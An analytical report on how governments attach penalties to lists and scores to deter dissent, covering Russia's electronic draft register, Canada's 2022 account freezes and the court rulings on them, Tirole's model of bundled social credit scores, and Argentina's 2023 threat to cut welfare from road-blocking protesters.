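A conscription summons automatically brings a ban on leaving the country, though sources disagree about when the ban starts. The Moscow Times says it starts when the summons is legally delivered, but *Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), says it applies from the day the enlistment office lodges the summons. If the agency is right, a man can first learn of the summons when a border guard stops him. According to EUAA's *Electronic military register*, border officials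 check the system for a summons and turn back anyone who has one. The enlistment office also automatically receives the details of people entering Russia.

A second set of restrictions starts if the man fails to report within 20 days of the date in the summons. He can no longer drive, take out a loan, or register a business, property or a vehicle. ateo.digital's *Restrictions after an electronic summons* says the tax service, the property registry, the traffic police and banks all receive his status automatically, though a commercial blog is a weak source. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons* describes one case consistent with this, in which the system itself generated a decision imposing five restrictions about 20 days after the appointment. The outlet belongs to the Ukrainian state, which has an interest in portraying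 the draft as harsh, but the restrictions it reports match those in the law.

The register took two years to come into general use. *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that a notice saying it was running in test mode in only three regions disappeared in May 2025. By October the authorities had begun blocking foreign travel on a large scale, according to the Russian news channel Baza, cited in *In Russia, mass blocking of foreign travel* (The New Times, 2025). A man can lift the travel ban only by visiting the enlistment office.

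The register penalises draft evasion, whatever the motive, so even a man who supports the war may lose his licence if he fails to report on time. Ignoring a summons at home is also not open dissent. But officials can choose whom to summon, so they could use the register against dissenters. In September 2022, before the register existed, the Russian monitoring group OVD-Info reported that police were handing call-up papers to men they had detained at protests against mobilisation. If such summonses were delivered electronically, the men would also be banned from leaving the country.

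Russia's parliament has also approved much the same restrictions for political offences. On 24 July 2026 the upper house approved two bills aimed at Russians abroad who are evading punishment, according to IMI Daily's *Russia's "Canceled Citizens"*, but President Putin had not signed them by that date. Any criminal conviction can trigger the restrictions, as can an administrative penalty for one of a short list of political offences, such as "discrediting" the armed forces or calling for sanctions. Mediazona's *No income in Russia, no property deals, no passports* (2026) notes that the authorities have widely used the discrediting offence against people who criticise the war in Ukraine.

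Under these bills the Ministry of Justice publishes a list, and the 14 restrictions begin the day after a name appears on it. Banks block online transfers and freeze funds. Property and vehicle registries reject applications, notaries refuse to act, and consulates decline to issue passports. Income from Russia, including pensions, goes into a special account. Mediazona says money can be withdrawn from it only for fines owed to the state and allowances for close relatives without income. A person who should no longer be on the list can apply to the ministry, which has 20 working days to decide, and then go to court. The restrictions never expire unless one of the grounds for removal applies, such as serving the sentence or returning to Russia.

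Someone abroad who left a fine for an anti-war post unpaid could then lose a flat, a pension or a passport. Russian police cannot arrest a critic in Berlin, so before such a law L might have been close to zero for an emigrant who never planned to return. The bills would raise L by threatening things that emigrants still need from home.

### Canada's frozen accounts

In late January 2022 protesters drove hundreds of vehicles into Ottawa to oppose Covid-19 rules, including a vaccination requirement for truckers crossing the border. They blocked the city centre for about three weeks, while other protesters closed border crossings. On 14 February the federal government used the Emergencies Act for the first time. The next day it banned people from joining, travelling to or supplying an assembly that could reasonably be expected to breach the peace, for example by seriously disrupting trade or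 traffic.

A companion order required banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to stop serving any "designated person", meaning anyone taking part in the prohibited activity "directly or indirectly". The finance minister said these institutions could act immediately and without a court order, according to The Logic's *Feds announced crackdown on blockade financing without the measures*.

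The order named nobody, so each bank had to decide which of its customers fitted the description. Banks relied mainly on names from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force. Its financial crime director, Denis Beaudoin, told a parliamentary committee that Ottawa and Ontario police supplied the names of suspects from their investigations, and that officers noted the number plates of trucks parked downtown (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Finance in the 44th Parliament, 1st Session*). A plate identifies a vehicle's registered owner, whose name can then be matched to bank accounts. According to the RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022), the list covered "influencers" in the protest and the owners or drivers of vehicles who did not want to leave, but no donors.

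The RCMP made 57 disclosures, covering 18 individuals and 39 vehicles, and financial institutions froze at least 257 accounts, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2022). That is about four and a half accounts per disclosure, because banks froze credit cards and company accounts as well as personal ones. Police also circulated 170 Bitcoin wallet addresses. According to records on openparliament.ca, a finance ministry official put the total at about 260 accounts holding 7.8 million Canadian dollars, while the minister put it at about 280 financial products and $7.9 million. A single payment processor accounted for $3.8 million of the minister's total, leaving an average of about $15,000 per product.

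Banks also froze a few accounts on their own initiative. Angelina Mason of the Canadian Bankers Association said the banks had applied their usual risk checks, for example to unusually large deposits, and had ignored leaked donor lists, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Finance in the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. According to openparliament.ca, a representative of the credit unions called freezing an account "the nuclear option" and said "you could count on one hand" the number they froze beyond the police list. Both groups had reason to play down their discretion, which may have been wide. RCMP meeting notes show that police advised the banks to "leverage the news" and use what they could find on social media.

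People did not always learn why their cards had stopped working. The order required no notice, and banks told some customers afterwards and others not at all. Beaudoin testified that officers had phoned some people before passing on their details, according to openparliament.ca, but he said in a later affidavit that nobody had contacted the suspects the Ottawa and Ontario police had identified. Both statements can be true if the calls went to truck owners. When a member of parliament asked what someone should do if police had listed them by mistake, the RCMP said to call the bank, which would then talk to the police.

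The freeze order lasted from 15 to 23 February. Shortly before it ended, the RCMP told banks that it no longer believed the listed people were taking part. As far as the finance ministry knew, banks then released every account. But Western Standard, a partisan outlet, quoted testimony in which Mason said that a customer's file would still contain "something" showing the freeze.

### What the government argued and what the courts decided

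The government told the courts that the sole purpose of the freezes was to discourage people from taking part in prohibited activities, and that they would stop applying to anyone who left. It also defended freezing joint accounts, because a protester could otherwise have kept spending through a spouse. An RCMP assistant commissioner said the measure "did encourage people to leave", National Observer reported, but he had no figures when a committee member asked how many protest leaders had left because of it. Police arrested 196 people and towed 115 vehicles within days of the first freezes, so departures that week are weak evidence that the freezes themselves made people leave.

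A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in February 2023 that the situation had met the threshold for an emergency. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, finding the declaration unreasonable and parts of both sets of rules unconstitutional. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeals on 16 January 2026 in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Under the ban on assemblies, someone who joined the crowd faced up to five years in prison. The court held that the ban violated freedom of expression because it covered peaceful people who were merely at the same protest as those blocking traffic.

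The appeal court took a narrower view of the freezes than the lower court had. The judges read the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure as protecting privacy, not as a general guarantee of access to one's property, so they held that freezing an account was not a "seizure". They found the violation in the exchange of information, because banks had to give customers' financial details to the police on a mere "reason to believe", without a warrant, prior approval or any way to challenge a designation. The court called the possible reliance on news and social media "troubling in the extreme".

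The court listed remedies, including a reliable source for names, prior authorisation and a means of review. Under the court's reasoning, a future government that adopted them would keep most of its power to freeze accounts, provided the emergency was valid and the prohibition covered only people who block roads.

The law may change again. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The government says that the lower courts judged its decision with hindsight, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Attorney General of Canada's *Memorandum of Argument* (2026) asks, among other things, whether enabling the freezes unjustifiably limited constitutional rights. In *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), the CCLA, one of the two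 groups, accepts that a government needs emergency powers in extreme circumstances but says that they threaten the rule of law. Filing deadlines run to May 2027, and there is no hearing date yet, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

### Why a listing is hard to escape

All three governments used identifiers that people already had for other reasons. China's identity number works best because nearly every service records it and no two people share one. Canadian police had to identify people from names and number plates, which probably helped to limit the number of freezes, although the government also kept them brief and the banks did not want to lose customers.

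A few organisations then did most of the refusing. Canada's six largest banks have more than 60 million customers, well above the country's population, so sending a list to six compliance departments is enough to apply it to almost everyone. Russia has one services portal and one property registry, and a single state company runs nearly all of China's railways. This concentration makes it easier to connect a list to a service, and it leaves the listed person with nowhere else to go. People on low incomes depend on welfare offices in the same way, as Argentina's government recognised when it threatened to cut off benefits to people who blocked roads.

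The refused goods are also hard to resell. If people could use each other's train tickets, a listed debtor could pay a friend 550 yuan for a 500-yuan ticket, and the ban would cost the debtor 50 yuan a trip. Printing the passenger's name on the ticket prevents this, and driving licences, passports and loans are also tied to one person. Money is harder to restrict, because relatives can spend it on someone's behalf. Gu used his in-laws' bank cards in this way, and Canada froze joint accounts to prevent such workarounds. Blocking them means penalising people who are not on the list.

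Mistakes spread through the same connections, and a wrong entry has to be removed everywhere it was copied. If each of ten services has a 95% chance of clearing an old entry on time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%. Copies can also end up in unexpected places. In Canada, the police list, which included people's names and birth dates, was sent to investment dealers by unencrypted email, according to Western Standard, which relied on another outlet's report.

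The person at the counter usually cannot correct a mistake, because the decision belongs to whoever made the entry. A Chinese debtor can appeal to a higher court, but a Canadian protester had to hope that the bank and the police would sort it out by phone. A Russian summoned in error through the register has to go in person to the enlistment office, whose staff are responsible for sending men to the army.

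## How can a score produce obedience without prison?

A score can produce obedience by combining a person's political conduct and ordinary decency in one rating. People who consult it to avoid cheats then avoid dissenters too, so citizens do much of the punishing and no bank or railway has to refuse anyone. Jean Tirole's *Digital Dystopia*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, models how such a score could work and when it would fail. The model isn't evidence that any existing score works this way. Tirole calls the paper "an exercise in (social) science fiction" and does not claim that governments or platforms have widely brought about such outcomes.

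### The citizen's two choices

Each citizen in the model chooses whether to treat other people well, for example by keeping a bargain, and whether to comply with the government or dissent. The citizen's total gain is:

(ve − c)a − θb + μRₛ + νRᵥᵥ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 for treating others well, 0 for not | the citizen chooses |
| b | 1 for complying, 0 for dissenting | the citizen chooses |
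| e | Benefit that good conduct brings to others | 1 |
| c | Cost of good conduct to the citizen | 1 |
| v | How much the citizen cares about that benefit | anything from 0 to 1, all equally common |
| θ | How much the citizen dislikes complying (negative for someone who enjoys it) | 0.1 or 0.6 |
| Rₛ and μ | Reputation among strong ties, and how much it matters | μ = 0 |
| Rᵥᵥ and ν | Reputation among weak ties, and how much it matters | ν = 1 |

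Strong ties are lasting relationships in which people know each other's conduct, and weak ties are passing ones in which they rely on a score. A citizen's reputation, which Tirole writes as v̂, is other people's estimate of that citizen's v. It equals the average v of everyone with the same visible record. People in the model want to look decent, and they don't care whether the person they are dealing with supports the government.

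The example is set in a city of strangers, so only weak ties matter. Without a public record, nobody has a reason to behave well, because good conduct means giving up 1 and even the most caring person gets no more than 1 in satisfaction from it.

Suppose the government now publishes two separate records, one of good conduct and one of politics. People with a high v behave well and the rest do not. Wherever the dividing line falls, the average v of the well-behaved group is 0.5 higher than that of the others. If the line is at 0.6, the averages are 0.8 and 0.3. Good conduct therefore earns 0.5 in reputation, and a citizen behaves well if v − 1 + 0.5 is at least zero, which is true for the half of the population with a v of 0.5 or more.

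The political record has no such effect. Since nobody's reputation depends on b, a citizen's only payoff from complying is −θ, and people comply only if θ ≤ 0. In the example, nobody complies, because most people mildly dislike complying (θ = 0.1) and a minority of committed dissenters dislike it strongly (θ = 0.6).

### One score for both

Bundling means combining political conduct and ordinary trustworthiness in one score, so that people who see the score cannot tell which of the two it reflects. In Tirole's version, the government gives a good score only to people who both behave well and comply, and blacklists everyone else. Booking.com does something similar on a small scale. Its default ranking takes account of whether a hotel pays its commission on time, which matters far more to Booking.com than to travellers.

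Let v̂1 be the reputation that comes with a good score and v̂0 the reputation that comes with a bad one. A citizen who behaves well and complies gets ve − c − θ + νv̂1. A citizen who does neither gets νv̂0. Behaving well while dissenting makes no sense here, because it costs effort and still leads to a bad score. So a citizen with θ > 0 complies if:

ve − c + ν(v̂1 − v̂0) ≥ θ

The term ν(v̂1 − v̂0) is the reputation a dissenter loses, and it acts as the price of dissent. In P = p × L, the chance of being identified (p) is 1 and the loss (L) is reputation.

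The price of dissent affects considerate people most. If it is 0.45, someone with a v of 1 will comply if θ is at most 0.45, while someone with a v of 0.7 will comply only if θ is at most 0.15. Someone who cheats customers already has a bad score and loses nothing by dissenting.

To find the price, one has to work out who ends up with a bad score. Suppose 20% of citizens are committed dissenters, and the mild majority comply if their v is above some cutoff x. The people with good scores then have an average v of (1 + x)/2. The people with bad scores are the committed dissenters, whose average v is 0.5, and the mild citizens below the cutoff, whose average is x/2. Weighting these groups by their size gives:

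v̂0 = (0.1 + 0.4x²) / (0.2 + 0.8x)

At the cutoff, a mild citizen is indifferent, so x − 1 + v̂1 − v̂0 = 0.1. The solution is x ≈ 0.649, with v̂1 ≈ 0.824 and v̂0 ≈ 0.373. The price of dissent is about 0.451, and 35.1% of the mild majority, or 28.1% of all citizens, do what a good score requires. Committed dissenters hold out because even the most considerate of them would gain only 0.451 by giving up dissent, which is worth 0.6 to them.

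| Committed dissenters | Cutoff for v | Price of dissent | Citizens who comply and behave well | Value of one citizen's compliance above which bundling pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 28% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.41 | 15% | 1.68 |

The price of dissent falls as committed dissenters become more common, because strangers think less badly of people with bad scores. If half the city would never comply, a bad score may well belong to a decent person with strong opinions. The lower price has only a modest effect on compliance in this example. When the share of committed dissenters rises from 20% to 50%, compliance falls by about 13 percentage points. About 10 of those points arise because fewer people are willing to comply at any price on offer, and the lower price accounts for the other two or so.

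Bundling also makes people behave worse towards each other. The share of citizens who behave well falls from 50% under separate records to 28% under bundling when a fifth of the city is committed to dissent, because dissenters no longer have a reputation to protect. The drop would be smaller if some people behaved well without a reputational reward, a possibility Tirole excludes for simplicity.

A government therefore has to decide how much good conduct it will give up for compliance. Tirole's government values citizens' welfare plus γ times the share who comply, and γ is higher for more autocratic governments. Welfare includes the benefits and burdens of good conduct and the discomfort of complying, but not reputation, because one person's gain in standing is another's loss. The last column of the table gives the γ above which bundling is worthwhile, on a scale where one good act brings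 others a benefit of 1. With 20% committed dissenters, bundling lowers welfare from 0.375 to 0.204 and raises compliance from 0 to 0.281, so it is worthwhile if γ exceeds 0.171/0.281, or 0.61. With 50%, the government has to value one person's compliance at more than one and a half good acts. Tirole concludes that bundling suits autocratic governments with fairly docile populations.

### Friends, rival scores and secret formulas

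Strong ties protect people from a bundled score. A colleague who has watched someone keep promises for ten years learns nothing about that person's character from a blacklist. If all relationships were like this, people could behave as they would under separate records, and nobody with θ > 0 would comply. Tirole does not prove that this is the only outcome, and adds that the score regains some influence if friends see each other's conduct imperfectly.

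Tirole notes in passing that Uyghurs in China have strong ties and find complying with the government especially burdensome. His model would predict that a score works badly in such a community, which fits the government's reliance on police and camps in Xinjiang. But a government that saw the Uyghurs as a security threat might have chosen the camps anyway.

The government also has to keep private ratings from competing with its own score. Lenders want to know whether a borrower will repay, not whether they signed a petition, so a private firm with the same data would leave politics out of its rating, and lenders would use that rating instead. Tirole observes that China's refusal to give private scoring companies permanent licences is consistent with this reasoning, but does not know whether it was the motive. The legal scholar Xin Dai, whom Tirole quotes, expects businesses to take an interest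 in the court list of defaulters but to regard many of the other official lists as "mostly noises". A government that wanted to use a score against dissent would therefore do best to add political information to a list that people already find useful. The journalist Liu Hu's listing among ordinary debtors is an example of this, whatever the court intended.

For the score to deter dissent, the government has to commit itself to a known formula that rewards good conduct. If officials instead decided each score after the fact, and disliked their opponents even slightly, they would give good scores to loyal people and bad scores to dissenters, whatever else these people had done. The score would then contain no information about decency, so strangers would ignore it and it would not deter anyone. The government must also hide the breakdown of each person's score, because a dissenter who could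 prove that their bad score came from a petition would lose little standing. Suining failed on both counts, because most residents did not know about the scheme and the published list of bad acts let neighbours tell a petitioner from a thief.

### Adding material penalties

Most real schemes threaten people with more than a poor reputation. In an online appendix, Tirole adds a material penalty P, such as higher prices or a travel ban, for everyone on the blacklist. The penalty changes behaviour in the same way as reducing the cost of good conduct from c to c − P. In the example with 20% committed dissenters, a penalty of 0.1 raises compliance from 28% to about 35%.

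A penalty for dissent alone can produce far more compliance. With separate records and a penalty P for dissenting, people comply whenever θ ≤ P. A penalty of 0.1 would make the entire mild majority (80% of citizens) comply, and half the population would still behave well. With a penalty of 0.09, no one would comply. Real dislikes vary more smoothly, but the comparison suggests that bundling is most useful to a government that can impose only small penalties. Tirole likewise finds that bundling produces more compliance as long as material penalties are not too large.

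Tirole suggests that a government able to impose large penalties might still use a bundled score because prisons are expensive, courts can be inefficient or corrupt, and openly punishing dissent brings international condemnation. Economic penalties are also wasteful, because a person who cannot buy a train ticket loses a journey that was worth more to them than it cost to provide. These arguments are weaker against automatic refusals like Russia's, which cost little once the linkage exists.

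A government also can't easily combine a bundled score with a separate penalty for dissent. People who received the penalty would cite it as proof that their bad score was political. Others would again be able to distinguish dissent from the other conduct that lowers a score, and the score would lose much of its force.

Daymude and colleagues prove that a harsh enough threat can also suppress all dissent without anyone being punished, provided the authority tolerates no dissent and detects all of it. The severity of a uniform punishment must be at least as great as any person's desired dissent multiplied by their boldness. The threat must therefore deter even the most determined person in the country, whereas Tirole's government can leave committed dissenters alone and still gain from bundling.

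### Guilt by association

Guilt by association means lowering a person's score because of whom they know or meet. Tirole models it in three stages. People first choose whether to comply, and those around them can see the choice. They then decide whom to associate with, and a relationship forms only if both sides want it. Finally, they choose how to treat the people they have accepted, and the government gives a bad score to anyone who dissents, behaves badly or associates with a dissenter.

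If everyone finds compliance at least slightly unpleasant, people sort themselves into:

- model citizens, who comply, behave well and refuse to associate with dissenters;
- compliers, who accept a bad score but do not dissent, so that model citizens will still associate with them;
- dissenters, whom model citizens shun.

Compliers are new. Under simple bundling, a person with a bad score had no reason to comply. Now dissent would cost them the company of model citizens as well as the good treatment they receive from them. If X₁ is the share of model citizens and s is the value of a relationship in itself, someone with a bad score complies when:

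X₁(e + s) ≥ θ

The left-hand side is a second price of dissent, which other citizens impose. It rises with the number of model citizens, even if the government does nothing more.

In the city with 20% committed dissenters, suppose s is 0.5 and the dissenters' θ is 1, since it must be above 0.6 for them to hold out against shunning. About 34% of people then become model citizens and 46% become compliers, so total compliance rises from 28% under simple bundling to 80%. Shunning imposes a penalty of about 0.5, five times what it takes to make the mild majority comply.

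The drawback is that model citizens cut off a fifth of the population, including people whose company they would have enjoyed. Tirole argues that the surviving relationships improve, because good conduct is less of a burden with fewer contacts. But the worked example behind this claim leaves out the loss of company, which the paper's appendix includes. With that loss included, the claim holds in this city only if s, the value of relationships, is below about 0.85. Above that, fewer people will give up some of their relationships for a good score.

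Guilt by association can also fail completely, because the same numbers allow another stable outcome in which everyone dissents. There are then no model citizens to shun dissenters, and a bad score carries no stigma because everyone has one. Anyone who wanted a good score would have to break off all contact with others. The outcome depends on what people expect of each other, so a government would have to persuade citizens that most of their neighbours will comply before the threat of shunning could work.

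Strong ties weaken this policy as they do bundling. In a society with only strong ties, every relationship survives and everyone dissents. Most people also deal with strangers, however, and Tirole shows that citizens in his model may then drop dissenting friends and relatives to protect their standing with those strangers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, damaged trust within families with much cruder methods. The household scores in Ji'an also penalize people for their relatives' conduct, although a family cannot drop a member as easily as a citizen in the model can drop a contact.

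Religious groups have long combined bundling with guilt by association. Calvin's church court in Geneva summoned people both for ordinary misconduct and for disrespect in church, and could exclude them from communion. Tirole cites an American case, *Bear v. Reformed Mennonite Church*, in which the church had excommunicated a man for criticising its excommunication policy. Outsiders who hear only that a church expelled someone cannot tell whether it was for drunkenness or disagreement. Neither church needed a prison, because members valued each other's company.

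### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model assumes that decency and dislike of compliance are unrelated. In practice, people might think that someone who obeys a brutal government is less decent, or that someone who supports an official environmental campaign is more so. Tirole examines this in a second version of the model, in which people can behave well or comply to any degree and both traits follow bell curves. Some bundling always increases compliance in this version. If the traits are unrelated and the government chooses the best weights for its purpose, average compliance rises by:

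(ν/2) × (spread of v / spread of θ)

The score is most powerful where people differ widely in decency but have similar feelings about the government. A correlation of ρ between these traits, whether positive or negative, multiplies the gain in compliance from bundling by 1/√(1 − ρ²), provided the government knows the correlation and can adjust the formula. At a correlation of 0.6, the gain is 25% larger than if the traits were independent. If decent people are much more willing to comply than others (ρ below about −0.71), the best formula deducts points for compliance, which officials would find hard to explain.

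A more fragile assumption is that nobody admires dissent. In Tirole's appendix, people also care about appearing independent of the government. If they care about this as much as about appearing decent, and the two traits vary equally and independently, the gain in compliance falls by 59%. A score would probably increase compliance least in a university department or an opposition stronghold, where a bad one might even earn admiration.

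Tirole also assumes that the records are truthful. Random mistakes do limited harm to the system. If officials wrongly blacklist one in ten people who have earned a good score, compliance in the city with 20% committed dissenters falls from 28% to about 24%, because good conduct is rewarded less often and a bad score is easier to excuse. Deliberate distortion is more serious. If officials sold good scores or used bad ones to settle grudges, people would have no reason to consult the scores. Tirole adds that rating people can itself spoil relationships, because people who know that others are rating them become guarded and fake their opinions.

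The share of strangers who check the score matters at least as much. If only half of them do, ν is effectively halved, and compliance drops from 28% to about 11%. The travel ban on Chinese defaulters doesn't have this weakness, because the booking system checks every customer.

### When scoring makes people better off

Tirole does not oppose scoring as such. In the city of strangers, separate records of good conduct raise the share of people who behave well from zero to half, and welfare from 0 to 0.375. More good conduct would be better, since even that of someone who does not care about others at all would benefit others as much as it burdened that person. In general, people do too little good when the benefit to others, e, exceeds the reputation that good conduct earns, and a score helps close that gap.

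Scoring can also make people do too much. Consider a gesture that costs the sender 0.45 and benefits others by 0.2, perhaps an elaborate birthday greeting to someone the sender hardly knows. A sender who cares fully about the recipient also gains 0.2 from enjoying the gesture, so the total benefit is at most 0.4, less than the cost. Yet with a public record everyone would make the gesture, because anyone who did not would look completely uncaring and lose 0.5 in reputation. An earlier draft by Tirole (2020) adds that rating some activities draws effort away from those that nobody can rate, such as kindness at home. Rating more activities can even reduce good conduct overall.

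Even a committed dissenter may be better off with a bundled score than with none. Without a score, the dissenter in the example has an average reputation of 0.5 and receives no good treatment from strangers. Under bundling, their reputation falls to 0.37, but they gain 0.28 from strangers' good conduct, which more than offsets the loss. Separate records would benefit them even more. Tirole expects governments to advertise the comparison with having no score. Opinion surveys in China have found that almost 80% of citizens support social credit, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*. This is consistent with Tirole's argument, but people may also support the system because they do not know about its political uses, or be reluctant to criticise it to a pollster.

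Experimental evidence casts some doubt on the benefits of scoring. In *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, Genevsky studied how people make economic decisions with and without access to each other's scores. They trusted each other less and cooperated less when scores were available. Tirole's result depends on people behaving better to earn a good score, so a fuller test would follow them over time as their conduct changed their scores. But the finding undermines the simple claim that more information about strangers makes people trust them.

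### Would a virtue score be fairer than the market?

In *A Dystopian Future?*, which he edited with Orgad in 2019, Wessel Reijers opens a philosophical debate about social credit by arguing against it. Drawing on Aristotle, he argues that virtuous people act well for its own sake, whereas a score gives them an external aim, such as a discount or a reputation. He adds, drawing on Hannah Arendt, that the best civic acts are often unexpected. A scoring system needs a list of approved acts in advance, so it can reward a donation to charity but not the founding of a new kind of political movement. And when access to trains or jobs depends on the score, people have to work at maintaining it, which leaves them less free to take part in politics.

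Jens van 't Klooster replies that critics hold social credit to a standard they do not apply to markets. Van 't Klooster points out that markets also shape people's characters through incentives. They reward skill at anticipating prices more than virtue, pay many diligent workers poorly, and favour people whose parents were successful. Philosophers as different as John Rawls and Friedrich Hayek accept this because they ask only whether the overall results are justifiable, not whether markets reward virtue. Van 't Klooster thinks that social credit can pass the same test.

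Van 't Klooster also argues that a well-designed score could make Western societies fairer. Citizens could decide together which conduct to reward, instead of leaving it to prices. They could also reward people in proportion to their virtue, and judge them by their own conduct instead of their parents' wealth. Van 't Klooster acknowledges that China's system lacks adequate appeals, invades privacy and is often opaque, but blames these faults on the institutions around it, not on scoring itself.

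Reijers did not reply in the same collection, but *The rise of cybernetic citizenship* (2022), written with Liav Orgad and Primavera de Filippi, responds to the comparison with markets. It likens social credit to personalised pricing, in which a seller uses each customer's data to set their price. Treating citizens this way makes their rights conditional, because someone with an equal right on paper to take part in public life may be unable to use it if their score is low. The article also disputes that scores are forward-looking, since they measure people against existing norms and so favour those who follow the norms over those who challenge them. Reijers (2024) again warned of conformism in a lecture.

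In *Seeing Like an Authoritarian State*, the legal scholar Cristie Ford answers van 't Klooster more directly. Ford agrees that markets do not give people what they deserve, but says they were never meant to, because they exist for exchange. Ford adds that markets are decentralised, while a state that scores its citizens has one centre of power and can use force. A score would not replace the market's unfairness, because China also has markets and inherited wealth. Orgad, in *Social Credit Systems*, takes a middle position, treating the objection to China's system as a matter of degree and the design of a democratic version as an open problem.

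Van 't Klooster is right that markets reward virtue badly, and Reijers's point about external aims would also count against many things few people object to, such as prizes for bravery and tax relief on donations. The argument about conditional rights is stronger. A poor person can criticise the government without becoming poorer, at least in a country where employers and officials don't punish people for their politics, but under a bundled score the criticism itself makes them worse off.

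Democratic control would not remove this danger, as Tirole shows by replacing the autocrat with a majority. Suppose that most voters disapprove of a minority's religion, politics or sexuality, and decide that people must hide it to get a good score. If the majority has no dealings with the minority, it loses nothing when minority members treat each other worse, so it gains from bundling conformity into the score, however little it values that conformity. Van 't Klooster's citizens could reach the same decision after long and fair deliberation. The minority would need a rule that keeps such matters out of the score and that the majority could not easily repeal.

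## What happened when governments attached a penalty to a particular protest?

In two well-documented cases, people protested anyway. Argentina's government announced in December 2023 that welfare recipients who blocked roads at a coming march would lose their payments. Thousands marched, but they left the capital's main avenue open. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou secretly used a Covid app to keep bank customers away from a protest, and thousands of customers gathered there the following month. Both governments penalized a single protest through something people already depended on, whereas the government in Tirole's model mixes politics into a general score.

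### Argentina's warning

Javier Milei became president of Argentina on 10 December 2023 with a programme of deep spending cuts. Argentine protesters have long blocked roads, a tactic known as a picket, and Milei promised in his inaugural speech that people who did so would not get paid. The first test of that promise was a march on 20 December, the anniversary of protests in 2001 during which 39 people died.

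Security minister Patricia Bullrich issued the "anti-picket protocol" on 15 December. According to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), it lets federal forces clear a roadblock without a court order. It also directs them to identify "perpetrators, accomplices and instigators" from video, record the vehicles that brought them, and report foreigners with temporary residence to the immigration authority. Three days later Sandra Pettovello, whose Human Capital ministry runs welfare, added the loss of benefits as a penalty. She said in a video that only people who went to the march and blocked the street would lose their aid, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government says it will take away welfare from protesters who block streets* (2023).

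On the morning of the march, Bullrich said that cameras and police officers would film the crowd, and that the Federal Police would use its biometric system and the national population register to identify people in the footage. Signs at Constitución, a railway station in the capital, read, "If you block roads, you lose your social plan", meaning their welfare payment. Loudspeakers repeated the warning, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Tension as government threatens to cut protesters’ welfare ahead of key march*.

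The government could probably identify fewer people than it implied. In June 2025 the security ministry told Amnesty International that specialist officers use facial recognition only after the event, on evidence from court investigations, and that a match merely informs an expert's opinion. The city had a separate live system for spotting fugitives, but courts had suspended it, and officials had used it to track people with no warrant against them. Amnesty traced national purchases of drones and face-matching software, all from August 2024 or later. The chance of being identified on the day was therefore probably low, but recipients who heard the loudspeakers could not know that.

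### Free movement, and a price for staying at home

Pettovello accepted that people have a right to demonstrate, but argued that others have a right to move freely and get to work. Bullrich added that protesters could still use squares and pavements. On this view, the penalty depends on where people protest, whatever their cause. The argument has some force, since obstructing transport is already an offence under Argentina's penal code and a roadblock disrupts the lives of people who have no part in the dispute. *Thousands take to the streets to protest austerity measures of Argentina's new president* (Rey and Calatrava, 2023) cites a University of Buenos Aires poll in which 65% of respondents supported banning blockades.

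The ministers did not keep to that distinction. Pettovello also said that anyone who had promoted, organised or taken part in the protests would lose access to dialogue with her ministry, which would include people who stayed on the pavement. Bullrich said that those who got the message would "act smartly and stay at home or at their jobs", which amounts to advising people not to march at all. A large march may also be unable to avoid the road. Eduardo Belliboni, leader of the left-wing group Polo Obrero, asked where 50,000 people were supposed to fit.

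The penalty was also unequal. A salaried worker who blocked a road risked only prosecution under the ordinary law, while a welfare recipient who did the same also risked losing their income.

The government also argued that many recipients had never marched freely. Some Argentines received their benefits through social organisations with links to government offices, and the government said organisers used this position to make people march. Pettovello told recipients that nobody could now force them. Her ministry stopped checking the attendance certificates these organisations issued, so that organisers could no longer get someone's benefits cancelled. On 19 December the government opened a hotline, 134, for recipients whose organisers had threatened to take away their benefits if they didn't march.

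Such a threat pushes people the other way, because they can lose their benefit by staying at home. Suppose organisers cut off 30% of the people who stay at home, while the government identifies and cuts off 10% of those who block the road. Someone who cares only about the money will join the protest, since that puts the benefit at less risk. If the organisers then lose the power to cut people off, the same person will stay at home, even though the government's penalty has not changed. A fall in turnout after December 2023 could therefore include people who had never wanted to protest as well as people who wanted to but were now afraid.

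It is hard to say how common the organisers' threats were. Bullrich said the hotline received more than 5,000 calls on its first day, but that figure counts calls, not verified complaints. Pettovello later reported over 1,800 complaints linked to the main welfare programme, according to the business newspaper El Cronista, and her ministry filed criminal complaints against people it accused of using recipients for political ends. Both figures come from ministers who wanted to weaken the organisations. Still, an organiser who could certify attendance could clearly put pressure on people who needed the certificate.

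### How many people marched

Rey and Calatrava of the Associated Press reported thousands of marchers, as did the Buenos Aires Times article *Anti-austerity protesters rally in first test of Bullrich's anti-picket protocol* (2023). The newspaper Hoy Día estimated that fewer than 20,000 people were in Plaza de Mayo, the square in front of the presidential palace. Belliboni mentioned 50,000 while arguing about the width of pavements and was not giving a count. Some later accounts say that few people came, which is fair only in comparison with his 50,000.

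The marchers changed their plans. Belliboni cancelled a rally outside Congress and sent people straight to Plaza de Mayo, which they reached without blocking Avenida 9 de Julio, the city's widest road. Buses and underground trains mostly ran as usual. Marchers still walked several blocks along other streets, and police struggled to stop them from filling a whole boulevard. Police lines also blocked the road at times.

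Organisers might have left the avenue open even without the threat to welfare benefits. Riot police lined the route, and Belliboni said the aim was to hold the event while avoiding provocation by the government. The government later said it would bill the organisers for the policing, which gave them a further reason to avoid confrontation next time.

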